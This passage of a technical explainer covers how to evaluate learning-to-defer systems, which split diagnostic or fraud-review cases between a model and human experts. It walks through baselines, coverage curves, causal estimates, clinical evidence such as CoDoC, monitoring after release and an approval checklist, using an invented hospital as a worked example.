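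Half of the people who took the course wrote accurate rules, and they scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the other half. The gap may exist only because more attentive workers both wrote better rules and answered better. Even so, it seems worth checking what each reader has learned before she starts work. In a deferral system, the lessons should also use deferred cases, because the model's strengths on the cases it keeps don't show how well it does on the cases she will see.

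### Judging an explanation

A builder who wants to add an explanation to the handover message should first test how it affects decisions. The builder should use deferred cases with known answers and assign messages to readers at random. The comparison group should get a notice of the deferral without the explanation. If that group got no message, the test would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of knowing that the system deferred the case.

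A third group can receive an explanation written for a different case. Suppose readers are right 80% of the time with the notice, 84% with the real explanation and 83% with the mismatched one. Three of the four percentage points gained then come from having something to read, perhaps because it slows people down, and only one comes from the content. Length can also distort the comparison, so *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which compares forms of handover between models, keeps excerpts, summaries and structured notes to the same length.

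The builder should report results separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. If an explanation raises readers' accuracy by 6 points when the model is right and lowers it by 8 when the model is wrong, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 57% of deferred cases. The builder should also report missed findings and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can hide a rise in one of them.

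An explanation takes time to read, which can reduce the number of cases a person handles. Suppose the reader at the invented hospital has 300 minutes and spends two minutes on each group B X-ray. She reads 150 of them and adds 15 correct diagnoses, because she is ten percentage points more accurate than the model. If an explanation raises her accuracy by two points but adds half a minute per X-ray, she reads only 120 and adds 14.4 correct diagnoses. The explanation therefore makes the system slightly less accurate, though it would be worth having if she had time to spare.

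To check whether the explanations are faithful, the developer has to test the router, or the model if the message explains the model's prediction. For a sample of messages, the developer removes the feature named in the message, runs the system again and counts how often the decision changes. The developer then repeats this with a feature of similar size that the message doesn't name. If removing the named feature reverses 140 of 200 deferrals and removing the other reverses 28, the explanations mostly identify something the router uses. If the counts are 30 and 28, they don't. The developer needs the second count because any edit to an X-ray can change the router's decision, whatever the edit removes.

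When a language model writes the explanations, the developer can also test them by changing the input that actually caused the deferral, such as the scanner type, and asking for a new explanation. If the new text still gives the same shadow in the left lung as the reason, it probably doesn't depend on how the router made its decision.

If tests show that an explanation improves readers' decisions but isn't faithful to the system's actual reason for deferring, the hospital can keep the useful part and drop the false claim. For example, it can write "Check the left lung" instead of "The system deferred this case because of the left lung". It should test the new wording too, because readers may follow an instruction less closely than a reason. An explanation that is faithful but doesn't help the reader can go in the system's log, where an auditor can find it and the reader doesn't have to spend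 time on it.

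## Testing the system before and after release

Testing a handover message compares two versions of the same system. Before releasing either one, the hospital should also check whether a simpler alternative would do as well. It should run every alternative on the same set of cases, all with confirmed diagnoses and none used to train the system or set its threshold.

### Five baselines

The first baseline is the model alone, which should be the best model the developer could train without a router, not the deferral system's own classifier with the router switched off. In the invented clinic, the full system got all 1,000 patients right. An ordinary classifier got 600 right and the doctor alone got 760, so the system gained 240 over the best simple option. Comparing the system with its own jointly trained classifier, which got only 400 right by itself, would overstate the gain as 600.

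The doctor's figure shows why the test should also include a person working alone. It should include a person who sees the model's advice on every case as well, the arrangement many hospitals would otherwise choose. *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis* offers a usable design for that comparison. Twenty-four clinicians from 12 institutions graded signs of macular degeneration, an eye disease, in four rounds. The rounds alternated between unaided and AI-assisted work, with a gap between them to limit the effect of memory, and the researchers measured both time and accuracy. If an advised reader at the invented hospital got 915 X-rays right, she would beat the deferral system's 912, but she would have to read all 1,000 instead of 300.

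The last two baselines are random deferral and a plain confidence threshold, both set to defer as many cases as the router does. With 300 deferrals, the invented hospital gets about 884 X-rays right if it defers cases at random, 897 if it defers those with the lowest model confidence, and 912 with the ideal router. A router that can't beat the confidence threshold doesn't justify collecting the reader's decisions.

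### Errors that the total hides

Using the earlier split between missed findings and false alarms, the hospital's errors look like this:

| | X-rays | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 43 | 75 | 118 |
| Reader alone | 1,000 | 35 | 76 | 111 |
| System, kept cases | 700 | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| System, deferred cases | 300 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| System, total | 1,000 | 53 | 35 | 88 |

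The system makes the fewest errors but misses more findings than either the model or the reader would alone. A report that gave only its 91.2% accuracy would leave out both this and the results for group C, where 40% of the answers are wrong and no person looks at the X-rays.

The reader made 30 errors on the cases deferred to her, while the model would have made 60 on the same cases. Comparing her 10% error rate with the model's 8.3% on the cases it kept could wrongly suggest that she is less accurate, so the hospital should always compare the two on the same cases.

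### Accuracy at every level of coverage

A single deferral rate can flatter a system, so the developer should plot accuracy against coverage. For the invented hospital, the number of correct diagnoses changes as follows:

| Share deferred | Random | Lowest confidence first | Largest benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| 10% | 883 | 877 | 892 |
| 30% | 884 | 897 | 912 |
| 40% | 885 | 907 | 909 |
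| 100% | 889 | 889 | 889 |

All three curves start at the model's accuracy and end at the reader's. The confidence rule's curve dips at first because the rule starts by deferring cases from group C, where the reader is less accurate than the model.

Drawing such a curve from one trained system requires a score that ranks the cases. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) trains a model to rank cases by the expected benefit of delegating them. The developer can then change coverage by moving a cutoff, without retraining. The score's accuracy matters most near that cutoff. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* shows, for its own score, that routing differs from the ideal only when the estimated and ideal scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

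Ponomarev also proposes an integral metric, which summarizes the whole curve in one number, and works out its best possible value. On CIFAR-10 photographs with recorded human answers, the method beat the existing methods it was compared with.

A simple measure of this kind is the average gain over random deferral across all deferral rates. In the hospital, the average gain is 14.6 correct diagnoses for the benefit ranking and 8.9 for the confidence rule, so the confidence rule achieves 61% of what is possible with these three groups. This percentage is useful for comparing methods but is a poor basis for approving one, because it doesn't show how a method performs at a particular deferral rate. If the hospital can defer only 10% of its X-rays, the confidence rule does worse than never deferring.

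### What replayed decisions leave out

Most published curves come from replay. The researcher takes cases that a person has already decided, lets the router choose which ones to defer, and uses the person's original decision for each deferred case. Replay is quick and puts no patients at risk, but it assumes that people would decide the same way with the router running.

The Serengeti and hospital experiments showed that a deferral notice alone can change those decisions, and the galaxy study showed that the mix of cases can too. Workload can also affect them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how many cases she has already handled, and gives its router that number along with each new case. It also keeps the share of deferred cases within set limits during training. With limits of 55% and 65%, the model decides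 about 40% of cases.

Suppose the invented reader is right on 90% of her first 200 group B X-rays and 80% of the last 100. The system then gets 902 right, while a replay using readings made while rested would predict 912. A replay could also underestimate the system's accuracy if the old readings came from longer shifts than she would work under the router.

### Estimating the effect of deferral

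*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) analyses deferral as if it were a medical treatment, measuring how much it changes accuracy on the deferred cases. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the person decides and one if the model decides, each scored 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of deferring a case is the person's score minus the model's, so it is 1, 0 or −1.

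In the easier of their two scenarios, the developer can run the model on every case, including those that went to a person. Both outcomes are then known for each deferred case with a confirmed answer. The average effect on deferred cases is

τ = person's accuracy on deferred cases − model's accuracy on deferred cases

In the hospital, τ is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The usual comparison, system accuracy minus model accuracy, gives only 0.912 − 0.882 = 0.03. Here τ measures the benefit to patients whose X-rays go to the reader, while the usual comparison averages that benefit over all the hospital's cases, 30% of which are deferred (0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03).

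One of the calculation's few assumptions is doubtful here. Palomba and colleagues assume that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on where the system sends the others, but fatigue and an uneven queue both violate this assumption. The estimate can still describe the deferral policy in use when the hospital collected the data, but it may not predict outcomes at a different deferral rate.

The other scenario is harder because the model's answers are missing for deferred cases. For example, the model's owner might refuse to share them with an outside auditor. A similar gap appears when a hospital starts using a model for work that doctors used to do alone, since nobody knows what a doctor would have decided on the cases the model now handles.

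Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. X-rays that score just above the deferral threshold go to the reader and those just below go to the model, but the two groups should otherwise be similar. The method fits one line to accuracy below the threshold and another above it, giving more weight to the closest cases, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

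If the model is right on 84% of X-rays just below the threshold and the reader is right on 89% just above it, deferring raises accuracy by about five percentage points near the threshold. The hospital should then defer slightly more cases if the fee is below 0.05, and slightly fewer if the fee is above 0.05. With no fee, the accuracy gap at the best threshold should be close to zero. The estimate doesn't apply to X-rays far from the threshold, where the reader might be much better or much worse than the model.

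This method requires, at a minimum, that the router's scores rank the cases. It also assumes continuity, meaning that the expected accuracy of the person and of the model would each change smoothly across the threshold. If the hospital used the same cutoff to order an extra scan, for example, the gap would include the benefit of the scan. The hospital can detect some violations of continuity in the data but can't prove that it holds. If the hospital can randomly assign cases near the threshold to the reader or the model, it doesn't need this assumption.

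This test needs many cases. Distinguishing 84% from 89% by the usual statistical standards takes about 720 X-rays just to each side of the threshold.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, using recorded or simulated human answers. They looked most closely at the most accurate method for each dataset. When the model kept 90% of cases, deferral raised accuracy on the remaining 10% by 26.5 points for CIFAR-10 photographs and 29.5 points for hate speech. For the photographs, this raised the whole system's accuracy by about 2.7 points. On the galaxy dataset, deferral lowered accuracy when the model kept less than 70% of cases. It raised accuracy when the model kept 80% or 90%, but those gains were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

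Estimates near the threshold behaved as expected on the synthetic data, where the gap was close to zero at the coverage with the best accuracy. On the real datasets, most gaps were not significant, and Palomba and colleagues suggest that small test sets are one reason.

Palomba and colleagues also split the chest X-ray results by sex. At 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men, while the gains for women were smaller and not significant at any coverage. Their conclusion that the system benefits men but not women is too strong, because a nonsignificant gain isn't evidence of no gain, and separate tests don't show that the two effects differ. The results are still a good reason to collect more cases from women before release.

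### Evidence from clinical readers

The best-known clinical evaluation is of CoDoC, a router for fixed diagnostic models. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and the work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

CoDoC defers based only on the model's confidence score. It uses past cases to estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of true diagnosis and clinician's opinion, then defers at the scores where clinicians do better than the model. For the British test, the researchers fitted these estimates on 12,169 mammograms, only 243 of which showed cancer. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds would fit the data equally well, so they smoothed the estimates before choosing a pair.

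The test set covered 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months, so a cancer that the original readers missed could count as their error. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers detected and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system clears. CoDoC has two rows for each workflow because the researchers tuned it once for each measure.

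| Who decides | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| | 68.3 | 96.9 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that deferring to two readers cut false positives by 25% and readings by 66%, compared with having two readers for everyone. The specificities in the last row imply a drop in false positives closer to 20%, or about 200 women in this sample, which is still a large improvement.

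The single-reader version's sensitivity is 3.2 points lower than that of two readers, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. Their claim that it is more accurate than two readers while using 15% of one reader's workload therefore needs more care. They allowed a margin of five points before calling a result inferior, and five points of sensitivity is about 21 cancers. Someone approving a system should convert such a margin into a number of patients before accepting it.

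The gains also depended on the model. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. The researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly with the other two. A hospital that changes its model should therefore repeat the test.

All these results come from replaying historical readings. No radiologist in the test received a case from CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. About 1.6% of the women in the British sample had cancer, but the rate among deferred cases could be very different, which might change how radiologists read them.

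*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar division of work for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and the combined system needed 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments on its test sets. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the AI replaced one of two readers of retinal photographs, and arbitration settled disagreements. This also reduced the reading burden, with comparable accuracy in some settings. The arrangement is more cautious because a person still reads every case, but it saves less work than deferral could.

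After replaying past cases and before live use, a hospital can run the router silently on incoming cases while people still decide every case. This tests the model on current patients and equipment, and it records a human decision for every case. But readers still see the same mix of cases as before, without handover messages, so measuring how they respond to the router requires a trial in which it assigns the work.

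Such trials have to be large when the disease is rare. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 68% to 63%, a trial that randomly assigned women to one of two workflows would need about 1,400 cancers in each group. At the cancer rate in the British sample, that means nearly 90,000 women per group. A smaller trial could still measure workload, delays and false alarms reliably, and the hospital could watch for missed cancers after release.

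### Watching the system after release

Leitão and colleagues describe how a deferral system can become outdated as new kinds of cases arrive, fraudsters change tactics in response to the system, and the people making decisions learn or change their minds. A trained router also may not suit experts who join later. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes a method that needs no training. It finds the labels that the model can't rule out and picks the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

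A deferral rate can rise for more than one reason. Suppose the invented hospital's rate goes from 30% to 40%. Group B may have grown, in which case the router is working as intended and the hospital needs more reading time. Or a new scanner may be making group A X-rays look like group B, so the router sends the reader cases that the model handles better. The hospital can find out which by running the model on the newly deferred cases and comparing its accuracy with the reader's.

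The deferral rate can stay steady while the model gets worse, particularly if the system keeps adjusting its threshold to hold coverage constant. The model may also have started making confident mistakes, which the router won't defer. Finding these requires checking a random sample of kept cases. If the model's accuracy on group A fell from 97% to 92%, the error rate on kept cases would rise from 8.3% to 12.6%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 365 checked cases. A hospital that handled 1,000 X-rays a week and checked 5% of the kept ones would need more than ten weeks to check that many, and longer if confirmed diagnoses arrive late.

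The router's uncertainty can provide an earlier warning. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* describes a router that can return a set of possible actions instead of a single choice. If "keep" and "defer" both appear in the set for more and more cases, the developer has reason to investigate before errors show up in confirmed diagnoses.

The habits of the people who review deferred cases need separate checks. A reader who learns that most deferred X-rays show disease may start to expect it in all of them. The hospital can mix in a few old X-rays with known answers and track her misses and false alarms on those. It should keep the difficulty of these test X-rays constant, or a harder set will look like a decline in her skill.

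### Switching policy when cases look unfamiliar

The estimates used in learning to defer become less reliable when cases change, which is when they matter most. In the Feedzai paper *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a system should switch deferral policies when it is uncertain. Pearson's 2024 thesis, which has the same main title, describes two methods in detail.

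The hard-switch method learns what fraudulent and legitimate applications looked like in the training data. If a new application resembles neither, the system sends it to an analyst, favoring analysts who have the best average records and still have time. It handles all other applications with ordinary learning to defer.

The gradual method instead reduces the system's confidence as applications become less familiar. It moves the classifier's probabilities toward an even split and each analyst's estimated accuracy toward that analyst's average. For example, if the system estimates 95% accuracy for an analyst who averages 80%, and the application's familiarity score is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted estimate is about 86%.

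Pearson tested both on synthetic bank account applications that a first model had flagged as suspicious, with random noise added to a fifth of the test cases. Five simulated analysts handled 40% of the cases. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056. "Unfamiliar cases only" is a simpler policy that sends analysts the applications least like the training data and leaves the rest to the model.

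| Noise | Hard switch | Gradual | Learning to defer | Unfamiliar cases only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

With high noise, the hard switch cost 18% less than ordinary learning to defer. With noise only in the numerical features, the two cost almost the same. The hard switch did better with high noise than with low noise, probably because heavily altered applications are easier to spot. The gradual method could still leave some of these applications to the classifier.

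A wider set of tests supports switching between the two policies. Ordinary learning to defer beat the unfamiliar-cases policy about 94% of the time when noise was low and analysts could take at least 40% of cases. With medium or high noise, the unfamiliar-cases policy did better about 78% of the time.

Real fraud may be harder to catch this way than random noise, which makes an application look strange. A competent fraudster tries to make an application look ordinary, and the system would treat a convincing fake as familiar. The test also used simulated analysts, so it doesn't show how well people handle cases that are new to both them and the system.

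### A checklist for approval

Someone asked to approve a deferral system should get written answers to these questions:

1. Does the system beat all five baselines on the same unseen cases, at a deferral rate the staff can sustain? If an advised reader is more accurate, is the saving in time worth the extra errors?
2. How many serious errors does it make on kept and deferred cases, and in each group of patients or customers?
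3. Did the people in the test see the real handover message, with a realistic workload and mix of cases?
4. Who established the correct answers, and could the model's or the expert's decision have influenced them?
5. If a report calls the system "non-inferior", how many additional missed cases would that margin allow?
6. What happens to deferred cases when the queue is full or the experts are absent?
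7. How many kept cases will someone check each week, and how long would it take to detect a harmful drop in accuracy?
8. Who has the authority to switch the router off, and what result would require them to do it?
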